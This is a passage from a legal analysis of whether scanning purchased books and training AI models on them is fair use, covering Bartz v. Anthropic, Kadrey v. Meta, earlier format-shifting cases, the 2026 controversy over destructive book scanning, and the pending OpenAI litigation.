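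Anthropic put the files in a single "research library", from which its engineers chose books for training. It trained two of its models on books from the scanned collection but used only a fraction of the collection for each, so it was hard for the company to explain every scan as a step in training.

### One file for one book

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one use, training, and that everything it did beforehand was part of that use. The authors suing it replied that building a library was a separate use, and that converting a book from print to digital infringed copyright even if the company had paid for the book.

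Judge Alsup agreed with the authors that he had to examine each use separately, but he ruled for Anthropic on the purchased books. He held that training was fair use, and he justified the scans on a different, narrower ground that would apply even to a book never used to train a model.

Judge Alsup started from ownership. Anthropic had bought the books "fair and square", and the first-sale doctrine let it dispose of them as it wished, so it could keep them in a company library for ordinary purposes. Scanning them saved shelf space and made them searchable. In his view, neither benefit is part of the author's creative contribution. Bulk is a property of the paper, and the location of a word is information about the text.

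Judge Alsup then noted that Anthropic destroyed each paper book as it made the file, so it finished with as many copies as it had bought. He found this an easier case than *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), in which the Supreme Court allowed people to tape television programs and watch them later, although each tape was an additional copy. There was also no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the files outside the company.

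He also considered the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The scan was a reproduction, but one copy had entirely replaced another, which he called an "unusual situation". He saw no derivative work because Anthropic had neither added nor removed content, and the authors had also given up that claim. Anthropic had not distributed any copies.

The authors had a decent economic argument. If the company could not have scanned used paperbacks, it would have had to buy digital copies from them, probably at a higher price. Judge Alsup assumed this was true but held that the loss did not count. He relied on *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), in which the Supreme Court wrote that copyright includes no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. But Kirtsaeng had bought textbooks abroad and resold them in the United States without making any copies. Judge Alsup extended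 the Court's reasoning considerably, and with little discussion, to say that a publisher may not charge separately for a new copy in another format.

The authors also worried that files leak more easily than paper. The judge answered that he saw no sign that Anthropic meant to redistribute its library or could not protect it from outsiders, and that the authors could sue over any further copies. But elsewhere in the order he noted that the library had no internal access controls and that hundreds of engineers could copy from it.

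He found that two of the four fair use factors favored Anthropic. The purpose of the scanning did so strongly, and the amount copied did too, because replacing a book with a scan requires copying all of it. He called market harm neutral and thought the creative nature of the books weighed slightly against the company.

This ground covers little beyond the replacement file. Anthropic's engineers had made other copies from the library for purposes other than training, and Judge Alsup refused to approve those. He wrote that the company had "dodged discovery" about them and that he could not tell what they were for. A developer that relies on this ruling can keep the scan of its paperback, but it needs a separate justification each time it copies the scan.

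### What the purchase added

The pirated files were in the same library as the scans, and engineers could use both for the same purposes. Judge Alsup held that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated files.

Anthropic argued that the pirated copies were fair because some of them would be used for training. Judge Alsup replied that the company had acquired them to build a permanent, general-purpose library, and that it kept even those it had decided never to train on. He doubted that anyone could ever show that a later fair use required pirating a book that was on sale, but he did not need to decide that. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had conceded that a research purpose does not entitle people to take any textbook they want, because that would destroy academic publishing.

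Anthropic also pointed out that it could have obtained the books lawfully without paying the authors, by borrowing them from a library or buying them used. This argument is better than it may seem, because a novelist earns no more from a secondhand sale than from a pirated download, so payment to the author cannot be the difference between them. Judge Alsup answered that Anthropic had not done those things.

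Secondhand books are limited in number, so a company that buys one takes it away from another reader, who may then buy a new one. A company that downloads a pirated file leaves no other reader without a copy and avoids buying one itself. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic's pirated files displaced demand "copy for copy". Anthropic's scans of purchased books replaced lawful copies, while the pirated files did not.

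The purchase was not the only difference between the scanned books and the pirated files. Anthropic also destroyed the paper copies it scanned, whereas a pirated file has no paper copy to destroy. The ruling therefore leaves some doubt about whether a developer may buy a book, scan it and keep both the paper copy and the scan.

Judge Alsup wrote that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of having stolen it earlier, though it might reduce the damages. Owning the paperback may not protect a developer that downloads someone else's scan. Alsup treated copying from a pirate site as infringement in itself and gave Anthropic no credit for owning some of the same titles on paper. The parties settled before a trial on the pirated books.

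### Earlier cases on changing the format

Judge Alsup relied largely on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* to support the format change. Texaco, an oil company, had paid for the scientific journals in its central library, and its researchers photocopied articles to keep at their desks. The courts held that the desk copies infringed. In 1992 the trial judge, Pierre Leval, remarked that putting a purchased article on microfilm to save space might have been a persuasive transformative use. The Second Circuit agreed in 1994 that the first fair use factor might favor a copy made mainly to save space.

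Texaco had not been making microfilm, so neither remark was part of the decision. The 1994 opinion also states that such copying "merely transforms the material object" that embodies the article. That statement favors publishers, so both sides quote *Texaco*.

Judge Alsup had to follow *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), a Ninth Circuit decision. Napster ran a service for swapping music files, and it defended some of the swapping as "space-shifting", in which people obtained files of music they already owned. The court rejected this defense because a person who used Napster this way also made the music available to strangers, and the copies multiplied into the millions. *Napster* helps Anthropic on this point because Anthropic did not share its scans.

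The Second Circuit's *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018) is more of a problem. ReDigi ran a marketplace for used digital music and designed its software to avoid making extra copies. The software broke a song bought from iTunes into blocks of about 4,000 bytes, sent each block to ReDigi's server, and deleted it from the seller's computer as it went, so the whole song never existed in two places at once. ReDigi compared this to a train leaving one station and arriving at another.

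The court held that ReDigi had still reproduced the music. A copy is a physical object, so storing a song on ReDigi's server created a new copy. Deleting the old file did not undo this, and the judges said the company's attempt to cancel out the effects did not allow them to ignore the statute. Judge Leval, whose remark about microfilm Judge Alsup had quoted in Anthropic's favor, wrote the opinion.

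If *ReDigi* is right, a scan is a new copy even if the paperback is destroyed, and Judge Alsup should not have written that the format change "added no new copies". But *ReDigi* does not rule out his result, because a reproduction can still be fair use. The company ReDigi lost on fair use because its customers bought used files instead of new ones from the record companies. In a footnote, the court added that copying music only to store it online for its owner would probably be fair. A scan that a company makes for its own library is closer to that kind of storage than to ReDigi's resale business.

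*Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, is harder to distinguish. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned print books and lent the scans free online. An affiliated organization kept the paper books in shipping containers, out of circulation. At first the Archive lent only as many digital copies of a title as there were paper copies in storage, a practice it called controlled digital lending. It later counted books held by partner libraries too, and for twelve weeks in 2020 it let up to 10,000 people borrow the same title at once. It offered more than 3.2 million copyrighted books, and its users borrowed about 70,000 a day.

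Four publishers sued the Internet Archive over 127 titles and won. The judges accepted that the Archive was not acting commercially, a point on which it was better placed than Anthropic. They still held that the scans served the same purpose as the paper books, which was to be read, and that the one-to-one ratio of loaned scans to paper copies made no difference. They wrote that turning a novel into an e-book is a standard example of making a derivative work, which is the copyright owner's right.

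Anthropic's supporters can fairly answer that Anthropic shared its scans with nobody, while the Archive gave its scans to 5.9 million users. The publishers were already licensing e-books to libraries, and the Archive advertised its service to those libraries as a free alternative. A company's private collection of scans doesn't compete for readers in this way. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit did not limit its reasoning to public lending. It said that digitizing a book is not transformative, while Judge Alsup said that digitizing can be transformative by itself. He discussed neither *Internet Archive* nor *ReDigi*, and as a judge in California he did not have to follow them.

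A developer sued in New York would therefore be unwise to defend its scan as a mere change of format, the ground that Judge Alsup considered narrow and safe. It would do better to argue that it made the scan for a new purpose, such as search, for which the same appeals court let Google copy library books.

### The objection from copyright owners

Kupferschmid (2026) argues in *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction* that the first-sale doctrine does not limit the reproduction right, so a company that buys a book may destroy it but may not digitize it first. He heads the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. His reading of the statute is correct, and the court in *ReDigi* read section 109(a) the same way.

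The objection does not apply to *Bartz*, though. Judge Alsup cited section 109(a), the first-sale doctrine, to establish that Anthropic could keep or dispose of its paper books. He excused the scanning as fair use under section 107, so it did not also need permission under the first-sale doctrine.

A stronger version of the objection starts with Judge Alsup's reasoning that Anthropic was entitled to keep the book on paper and had simply kept it in digital form instead. The right to keep the paper copy comes from the first-sale doctrine, and he relied heavily on it to justify keeping the digital one. Congress limited that right to one physical copy, but he in effect transferred it to a different copy through fair use. Congress did write a rule for replacing copies, in section 108, but gave it only to libraries and archives.

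But Section 108 expressly preserves fair use, so Congress did not mean it as a complete list of permissible replacements. Fair use also depends on how a copy affects the copyright owner's legitimate sales, so it is plainly relevant that the user has already bought the book. On balance, the ruling seems defensible for files that stay secured within one company, but much less so as a general rule that anyone who owns a book may have it in any format. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz notes in *Fahrenheit 451 or Rainbows End* (TechnoLlama, summer 2026) that American law has no general exception for format-shifting, and that there is little legal authority even for digitizing one's own LPs.

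### If the developer keeps, resells or rescans the paperback

A developer that keeps a paperback after scanning it has two copies where it bought one. Anthropic destroyed its books, but Judge Alsup did not say that keeping them would be infringement. He thought Anthropic's scanning was "even more clearly" transformative than the copying in earlier cases where the number of copies had risen, and in some of those cases the copying was fair. So destroying the book helps but is probably not essential. Guadamuz also says on TechnoLlama that the ruling rests on substitution and doesn't require anyone to destroy a book. He adds that it gives companies a legal incentive to do so, which he thinks should not exist.

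A developer could try to get the same benefit as shredding the paper book by sealing it in storage. Then only one copy is in use, and the company still has the original if someone challenges the purchase. The Internet Archive stored its paper books in shipping containers and still lost in court, but it lost because it lent the scans to the public. For a file that nobody outside the company reads, storage ought to be nearly as good as shredding, though no court has said so.

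Reselling the paperback is riskier, though the sale itself is lawful. After the sale, the file is an extra copy of a book that someone else owns. If each buyer scanned the paperback and resold it, ten companies could each have a full digital copy from a single purchase, and Judge Alsup's argument about one file replacing one book would justify at most one of those copies. The developer would have to show that its file served a new and specific purpose. It could cite Google, which returned the library books it scanned and still won, but Google had a specific use for its scans. A file kept for general reference after the book is sold looks much more like Anthropic's pirated library.

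A company that resells its books therefore has a weaker defense than one that pulps them, even though reselling puts the books back into readers' hands.

Scanning the book twice raises a smaller problem. If the first scan is blurred and the developer deletes it, one file still replaces one book. If the developer keeps a file for each of two teams, it hasn't bought a book for the second file, which resembles the copies on the desks at Texaco. Judge Alsup approved the copying of entire books partly because there was "no surplus copying". Contractors can also create surplus files without the developer noticing. Alsup mentioned that Anthropic's scanning vendors might have made their own copies, but neither side had raised the issue, so he didn't rule on it. A careful developer would require its vendor to delete all its copies after delivery. A developer that needs two library copies can buy a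 second used paperback for very little.

### The book buying of 2026

Anthropic tried to keep its scanning quiet. Common Dreams (2026) quotes an internal memo, made public in the lawsuit, that describes "Project Panama" as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". In the memo, Anthropic told employees not to discuss the project in public areas. Judge Alsup described the scanning in his June 2025 order, but it caused wide public anger only in July 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media reported that secondhand booksellers were receiving large orders from buyers they could not identify. One seller who used to sell about 20 books in a good week had been selling hundreds a week since April. The seller suspected AI companies but had no clear evidence.

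The same report described an offer by ISBNdb, which runs a book database, to source between 1,000 and 1 million printed books for AI developers. ISBNdb took the offer down nine days later. According to 404 Media, the company said it "has never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and that the page had been "a test of market interest". If so, the page is evidence only that ISBNdb thought there might be customers.

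Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*, reports that a company called 2077AI asked an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem for 3,001 titles, to be shipped to China. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, on subjects such as business, engineering and medicine. Those years were just before ChatGPT's release, so a buyer could be confident that people had written the books. This doesn't prove what the books were for, and 2077AI did not answer questions.

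404 Media then found firmer evidence by hiding a tracking device in a rare book that it expected an AI company to buy. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* follows the device to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas known as VGT3. Employees there said their whole job was to receive huge shipments of printed books and cut off the bindings, which destroys the books but makes scanning faster.

Before the Amazon investigation, Guadamuz had written that he saw no evidence that AI companies were destroying rare or unique titles, only that booksellers had sold some rare books. The tracked shipment provides some of that evidence, because it connects a rare book to a building where workers cut books apart. It does not show how many rare books go there, or whether any was one of the last copies. Anthropic told Sataua that it buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its programs "acquire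 or destroy rare or antiquarian books".

Rarity makes almost no difference under copyright law. An owner may destroy the last surviving copy of a novel as freely as a copy of a bestseller. Section 106A of the Copyright Act lets some visual artists prevent the destruction of their works, but the definition of those works excludes books.

Critics have therefore turned to competition law. On August 21, 2026, more than a dozen advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. CBS News' *AI companies accused of hoarding and destroying millions of books* (2026) names the Consumer Federation of America and the Demand Progress Education Fund among them. In their letter, the groups argue that books written before generative AI are a limited resource, and that large developers who scan and destroy them keep them from smaller rivals. They want the commission to decide whether this is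 an unfair method of competition under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. They also suggest that it use Section 6(b), which lets it demand information from companies it has not accused of anything. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reports that the groups are not asking for limits on training.

*AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, takes the other side. It endorses Jack Nicastro's argument in the magazine *Reason* that destructive scanning is an efficient way to turn print into text and helps companies comply with copyright law. The point about compliance is fair, given what Judge Alsup held. The groups' theory is also weak for most books, because when a developer pulps one paperback of a popular novel, its rivals can buy another for a few dollars. The theory is much stronger for a specialist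 title with only a few copies left, because the company that scans the last one may hold the only copy of the text.

A developer could remove most of the competition problem by keeping the paper books or sharing its scans with rivals, but under *Bartz* either step would weaken its copyright defense.

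## Deciding whether training on the book is fair use

The developer now has a lawful scan of the paperback, but it needs a separate justification to copy that scan for training. Two federal judges in San Francisco considered such copying in June 2025. Judge Alsup held in *Bartz* that Anthropic's training was fair use. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025). But he thought Judge Alsup was wrong about the most important of the four fair use factors, and he expected authors with better evidence to win most such cases.

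Training software works from copies of the text. Developers often describe training as extracting patterns from text, and nobody owns the patterns of English. This reasonably describes the purpose of training, but it leaves out the copies.

### One sentence in the training files

Suppose page 212 of the novel has the book's title at the top and contains the sentence "The harbor was quiet." In *Bartz*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed four kinds of copies, and the sentence would pass through each.

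1. Engineers choose the novel for training and duplicate its file from the library into a training set. This working copy still has the title and page number on every page.
2. Software removes headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated text, which produces a cleaned copy. The sentence about the harbor has not changed.
3. Software turns the text into numbers, using a dictionary that the developer made. With invented numbers, the tokenized copy of the sentence might read 5, 812, 9, 377, 2. Anthropic also reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study", so looking up the numbers could return a slightly plainer sentence than the novelist wrote.
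4. The finished model keeps a "compressed" copy, or so the authors claimed. They said that it had mapped the relationships between word fragments so completely that it could recite books almost word for word.

Training software repeatedly copies the tokenized text. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate how many times it had copied each book.

Judge Alsup assumed, without finding, that the authors were right about the compressed copy. The developer needs a defense for the first three copies even if the finished model has kept no trace of the sentence.

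### What next-word counts keep and lose

A program far simpler than a language model can illustrate learning from text without storing it. The program reads two sentences, "The harbor was quiet" and "The street was empty", and counts which word comes directly after each word.

| Word | Next words, with counts |
|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | The 2 |
| The | harbor 1, street 1 |
| harbor | was 1 |
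| street | was 1 |
| was | quiet 1, empty 1 |

The program can now write by starting with "The" and choosing each next word in proportion to the counts. It picks "harbor" after "The" half the time and "quiet" after "was" half the time, so it can produce four sentences with equal probability. Two are the originals, and two are new: "The harbor was empty" and "The street was quiet". The counts preserve the pattern in which "was" links a place to a description, but not which place was quiet. Even so, half of what the program writes is an exact copy of a sentence it learned from.

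Suppose the program instead counts what follows each pair of words. "Harbor was" leads only to "quiet", and "street was" leads only to "empty", so the program can write only the two original sentences. With one more word of context, the statistics now store the text. If the program also counted words in hundreds of other books that describe harbors as busy, frozen or crowded, the original sentence would be one of many it could write.

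A language model has no such table. As Judge Chhabria described training, software removes a word from a passage, has the model predict it, and updates the model according to whether the prediction was right, repeating this billions or trillions of times. The model also uses far more than two words of context. It may therefore retain more of some passages in a novel than of others.

Both versions of the small program had to read each sentence in full and in order before they could count anything. The developer could delete the sentences afterward but could not avoid copying them first.

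### The cartridges in *Sega v. Accolade*

Courts have excused copying of this kind before. In the early 1990s Accolade, a video game company, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license. It bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, converted the cartridges' code into a form people could read, and printed it out. Its engineers compared the printouts to learn how a game had to communicate with the console. They described those requirements in a manual, without including Sega's code, and Accolade used the manual to make its own games.

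Sega sued over the copies Accolade made while taking Sega's code apart. In *Sega Enterprises v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that an intermediate copy can infringe even if the final product does not. But it found Accolade's copying fair because copyright did not protect the console's functional requirements, Accolade had a legitimate reason to learn them, and taking the code apart was the only way to do so. The court did not count competition from Accolade's games against Accolade, since copyright gave Sega no monopoly on games for its console.

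A developer can describe training the same way. It bought the paperback, as Accolade bought the cartridges. It makes training copies, as Accolade made printouts, and it ends up with general knowledge about language that no novelist owns.

Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison because Accolade wanted only the technical requirements, not Sega's creative work. A language model learns from the choice and order of words, which is how a novelist expresses ideas. He made the same point about Google's book search, which would work just as well on a book full of gibberish, whereas Meta's models needed good writing. The evidence in *Bartz* supports him, since Anthropic particularly valued books for training because they contained "good writing" of the sort "an editor would approve of".

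The developer's best answer is section 102(b), which leaves methods free to everyone. A novelist's technique for delaying bad news is visible only in the sentences that use it, so anyone who wants to learn it has to study those sentences. Judge Alsup took roughly this view. He thought a person who memorized the modern classics for their exceptional expression and then wrote in a blend of their styles would plainly not infringe. This is persuasive about learning the technique but less persuasive about making the copies, because the person in his example read the books without duplicating them.

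### Where the two judges agreed

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. Meta had trained its Llama models on copies of their books from pirate collections. It had first tried to buy licenses and discussed spending up to $100 million, but publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for training, and only one quoted a price. After the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to use the pirated books. It downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

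The two judges reached the same result on every factor, as the table shows, though on the fourth they did so for opposite reasons.

| Fair use factor | *Bartz*, on the training copies | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta |
| Nature of the work | Favors the authors | Favors the authors |
| Amount copied | Favors Anthropic | Favors Meta |
| Effect on the market | Favors Anthropic, because competition from new works does not count | Favors Meta, because the authors had no evidence of such competition |

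On the first factor, Judge Alsup called training transformative, "spectacularly so", because people read novels, whereas Anthropic used them to build a tool that responds to requests with new text. The authors argued that training a model is like training a person to write, and that they should be able to forbid it. He thought the comparison helped Anthropic, because an author may charge for a copy of a book, but nobody expects readers to pay again each time the book influences their writing. The authors also cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, but he distinguished that case because the developer had built a legal search tool, not a model that writes.

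Judge Chhabria agreed that training is highly transformative, which counted in Meta's favor under the first factor. But he did not think a model reads as people do, and he noted that teaching a student helps one person create, while anyone can use Llama to write. He also gave some weight to Meta's commercial purpose, since the company expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, but not enough to change the result. In a footnote, he warned that training a model specifically to produce substitutes for the books it learned from could be less transformative. A developer that trains on romance novels to sell a romance-writing program should therefore expect more trouble than one that builds a general assistant.

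The second factor favored the authors in both cases because their books are creative, but neither judge gave it much weight.

Under the third factor, both judges asked whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose, and both accepted even the copying of whole books. Judge Alsup stressed that the authors did not allege that any of their text had reached anyone through Claude, and that Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users. The authors' stronger argument was that Anthropic did not need their books, because it could have paid staff writers for good examples, hired engineers to improve bad ones, or spent more on electricity for longer training. Judge Alsup accepted that all this was possible, but Anthropic needed billions of words for each model. Even with many other kinds of text, it would have needed hundreds of thousands of books, so he found using any one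 of them "about as reasonable as the next".

That reasoning is odd from an individual novelist's perspective, because no single book is necessary when a model learns from hundreds of thousands, yet the large total makes it reasonable to copy each one. Judge Chhabria reached the same result more simply, by observing that a whole book trains a model better than half a book. He noted that this argument would count somewhat against Meta under the fourth factor, since a better-trained model is also a better competitor.

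### Schoolchildren and a flood of books

The authors who sued in *Bartz* predicted that language models would bring an explosion of competing books. Judge Alsup assumed they were right but held that it made no difference. He wrote that their complaint was the same as objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce competing works. He cited *Sega* for the point that the Copyright Act encourages new writing and does not protect authors from competition.

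Judge Chhabria, writing two days later, called this an "inapt analogy". A child who learns to write may eventually produce a few books, but one adult with a language model can produce any number of them with very little time or creativity, and can offer them for almost nothing. He thought this could reduce human authors' sales so much that many would stop writing, which is what copyright exists to prevent. This theory, called market dilution, applies even if the new books copy nothing, because a reader might still buy a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one.

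He expected some authors to suffer more than others. Readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He thought gardening manuals and lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson were more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. An author could make a serious dilution argument if the developer's paperback is a little-known spy novel, but probably not if it is *The Catcher in the Rye*.

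Judge Alsup's position is strongest as a point about what copyright covers. A novelist owns the sentences in a spy novel but not the spy genre, so a rival may take the novelist's readers with a different spy story. On this view, producing such stories faster makes the competition worse for authors but does not make it a legal injury.

But a defender of market dilution can reply that the developer is asking the court to excuse its copying of a protected book, and that nobody is suing over the new spy stories. Section 107 directs the court to consider how that copying affects the market for the book, and does not limit the inquiry to effects caused by infringing works. The comparison with schoolchildren also leaves out the copying. Children usually learn from books by reading them, which involves no exclusive right, so a court never has to ask whether their later novels compete with anyone's.

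Proving that the copying caused the harm is harder. Judge Chhabria thought courts should compare the actual market with one in which models exist but have not been trained on copyrighted books. A model trained only on old books and licensed text might also flood the market, though somewhat less skillfully, and the authors could blame unlicensed training only for the difference. One novel would contribute almost nothing to that difference. Courts partly address this problem by asking what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, but each author is then claiming for harm caused by the whole collection.

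Sag (2026) makes this objection to the New York court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, arguing that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms. Judge Chhabria had borrowed the term "indirect" substitution from an earlier article by Sag, who thought such harm should not count unless the model's output infringed. In the brief, Sag now allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

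### How the authors in *Kadrey* lost

Judge Chhabria thought authors would often win by arguing market dilution, but he ruled against the thirteen authors suing Meta because they had hardly raised it. Their complaint did not mention it. They claimed instead that Meta had deprived them of license fees and that Llama could reproduce their books, although neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books.

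Meta's expert found no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books after Llama 3 was released. The authors offered a few pages from their own expert, who cited articles about machine-written books appearing on Amazon. Judge Chhabria could not tell from this whether Llama had written, or could write, any of those books, whether they competed with Silverman's memoir or anyone else's work, or how many sales they had taken. The authors also had not compared Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books.

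Meta had the burden of proving fair use. But once it offered evidence that its copying had done no harm, the authors had to answer with evidence of their own, and the judge would not assume harm without it. In the case against the Internet Archive, the Second Circuit had inferred harm without sales figures. The judge distinguished that case because readers there could download the very books that the publishers were selling.

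He wrote that the result "may be in significant tension with reality" and did not mean that Meta's training was lawful. The ruling bound only the thirteen authors, since they had not yet brought a class action to judgment. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an entry in its index of fair use cases, records the outcome as "Fair use found". That is correct, but someone who read no further would badly misjudge how much the ruling helps the next developer.

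The discussion of dilution also has limited authority, because Judge Chhabria did not need it to rule for Meta and no other judge has to follow it. Later plaintiffs can use it as a list of the evidence they should collect, though much of that evidence will be expensive to obtain. Sales records can show whether a genre is shrinking, but comparing models trained with and without copyrighted books would be difficult without the developer's data and computers.

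### Whether a lost license fee counts

Authors could argue more simply that the developer should have paid for permission to train, but that argument is circular. Suppose the publisher of the paperback would have charged $100. The publisher was entitled to that fee only if training is not fair use, so a court that counts the lost $100 against fair use assumes the answer to the question it is trying to decide. Every copyright owner could make the same argument in every fair use case, since the defendant never paid for the use in dispute.

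Both judges accepted this objection. Judge Alsup assumed that a market for training licenses could develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. Judge Chhabria called the licensing theory and the theory about reproduced snippets "clear losers". He also wrote that developers will generally have to pay for licenses, by which he meant that they will have to pay if some other harm, such as dilution, defeats their fair use defense. He did not think the lost license fees could themselves be that harm. He expected companies to find a way to pay if they had to, and he rejected Meta's warning that a ruling against fair use would halt the technology.

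Copyright owners respond by citing *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which the Second Circuit counted lost license fees because Texaco could have paid for its photocopies through an established clearinghouse. The judges saw the danger of circularity, so they limited the rule to markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. They also reasoned that the claim to payment is stronger when paying is easier. This makes sense, because one reason to excuse copying is that the two sides could never have made a deal, and that reason doesn't apply when a working market exists.

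The Copyright Alliance argued in an October 2026 brief that robust licensing markets for AI training now exist, citing agreements that included one between The New York Times and Amazon. Sag replies that in many of these agreements companies are paying for access to material or an end to litigation, so the agreements do not establish a general market for training rights, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The developer with the paperback is a clearer test case than most companies because it already has access to the text, so any fee it paid would be only for permission.

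Even in New York, *Texaco* does not settle whether lost licensing fees count against fair use. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a fee. The Second Circuit refused to count the lost fee because the use was transformative. Under these two decisions, the more transformative a court finds training under the first factor, the less the lost fees matter. That explains why the Copyright Alliance began its brief by denying that training is transformative at all. It also cited the Third Circuit's ruling of September 29, 2026 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which gives copyright owners a recent appeals court decision on AI training to rely on.

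### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

Two parts of the federal government have taken opposing positions on market harm. The Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a report on generative AI training in May 2025, a month before the San Francisco rulings. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* notes that the report was a prepublication version issued under Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights. The office concluded that some training would be fair and some would not, depending on which works were used, where they came from, what they were used for and what controls were placed on the model's output.

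The office accepted market dilution, while admitting that it was in uncharted territory. It reasoned that the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market, and that a flood of works in the same style can reduce sales of the originals. It also thought lost license fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It said that where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no market to harm and the fourth factor may favor the developer. Judge Chhabria was closer to the office's view on dilution than Judge Alsup was, but both judges disagreed with the office on licensing.

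On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department sided with the developers in the consolidated OpenAI litigation in New York. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views in a case to which it is not a party. The United States (2026) argues that training on written works is "extraordinarily transformative", that harm counts only when a use provides a substantial substitute for the author's own expression, and that Judge Chhabria's theory confuses training with what people later do with the model. It also argues that the Copyright Office's report deserves no deference. The statement addresses only training and treats collecting the books and producing output as separate questions. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), the filing appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases and is advisory,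 without legal weight.

The department gave the example of the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. If training and later writing were a single use, the department argued, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. This is a better example than schoolchildren because Didion actually made copies, but it does not address the point about scale, since she could not write a million books.

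The department also applies the separation between training and output inconsistently. It excluded competing books from the analysis because they come from a later use of the model, but it counted the stories, songs and scripts that people write with finished models as public benefits. Training alone neither gives the public stories nor takes readers from novelists. If the analysis includes the good outputs, it should include the bad ones too, and a court could then decide that the benefits outweigh the harms. The department made that argument in the alternative, and it is the sounder one.

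Its concern about competition between developers deserves some weight. If training required licenses, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. The department took no position on whether a licensing system could work in practice.

### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The next major ruling is likely to come from Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan, who is handling the consolidated lawsuits by authors and news organizations against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times filed its suit in December 2023. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations each asked for summary judgment, a decision made without a trial, based on facts that nobody can reasonably dispute. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed the same day, covers the book authors' cases.

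The authors in *Bartz*, the San Francisco case, did not object to anything Claude wrote, but the New York authors do object to ChatGPT's output. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports their claim that ChatGPT can produce accurate summaries of their books and outlines for sequels, and that these infringe. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures could be accurate, since the first measures what users received and the second measures what OpenAI copied.

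Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the news organizations opposed the fair use motions in October. Outside groups filed briefs at the end of that month. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that OpenAI selected favorable briefs and left out those for the other side and one from the Wikimedia Foundation. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither party and thought that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

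Judge Stein had not ruled when Rijo wrote on November 2. Three days later, Williams (2026) found the question still unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Neither San Francisco decision binds Judge Stein, who must follow the Second Circuit, including its rulings on Texaco's photocopies and Google's book scans.

### What the purchase is worth at this step

Buying a book matters less to whether training on it is fair use than to whether scanning it is. Judge Alsup held that training was fair use without distinguishing between the copies Anthropic made from purchased books and those it made from pirated ones. The purchase mattered to him at an earlier step, because it gave the company a lawful library copy to start from. He read *Sega* the same way. Accolade had bought its cartridges before making further copies, and he saw nothing in the decision that would give a fair user a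 free first copy as an "artificial head start".

Judge Chhabria gave the purchase even less weight. He rejected the authors' claim that Meta automatically lost because it had not started with authorized copies, since a fair use analysis decides whether a copy is unlawful. He considered the downloads in light of their purpose, training, and thought the loss of isolated sales to AI developers was too minor to change the outcome. Using pirated sources could still have hurt Meta's fair use defense if its downloads had supported the pirate libraries, for example through advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this.

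The Copyright Office took a middle position, that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against fair use but not decide the question. The Copyright Alliance wants it to weigh heavily. Sag treats the source of the books as part of the fourth factor and accepts that lawful access may sometimes be relevant there. Under any of these views, a developer that can prove it bought the book can answer the objection that its copy was pirated.

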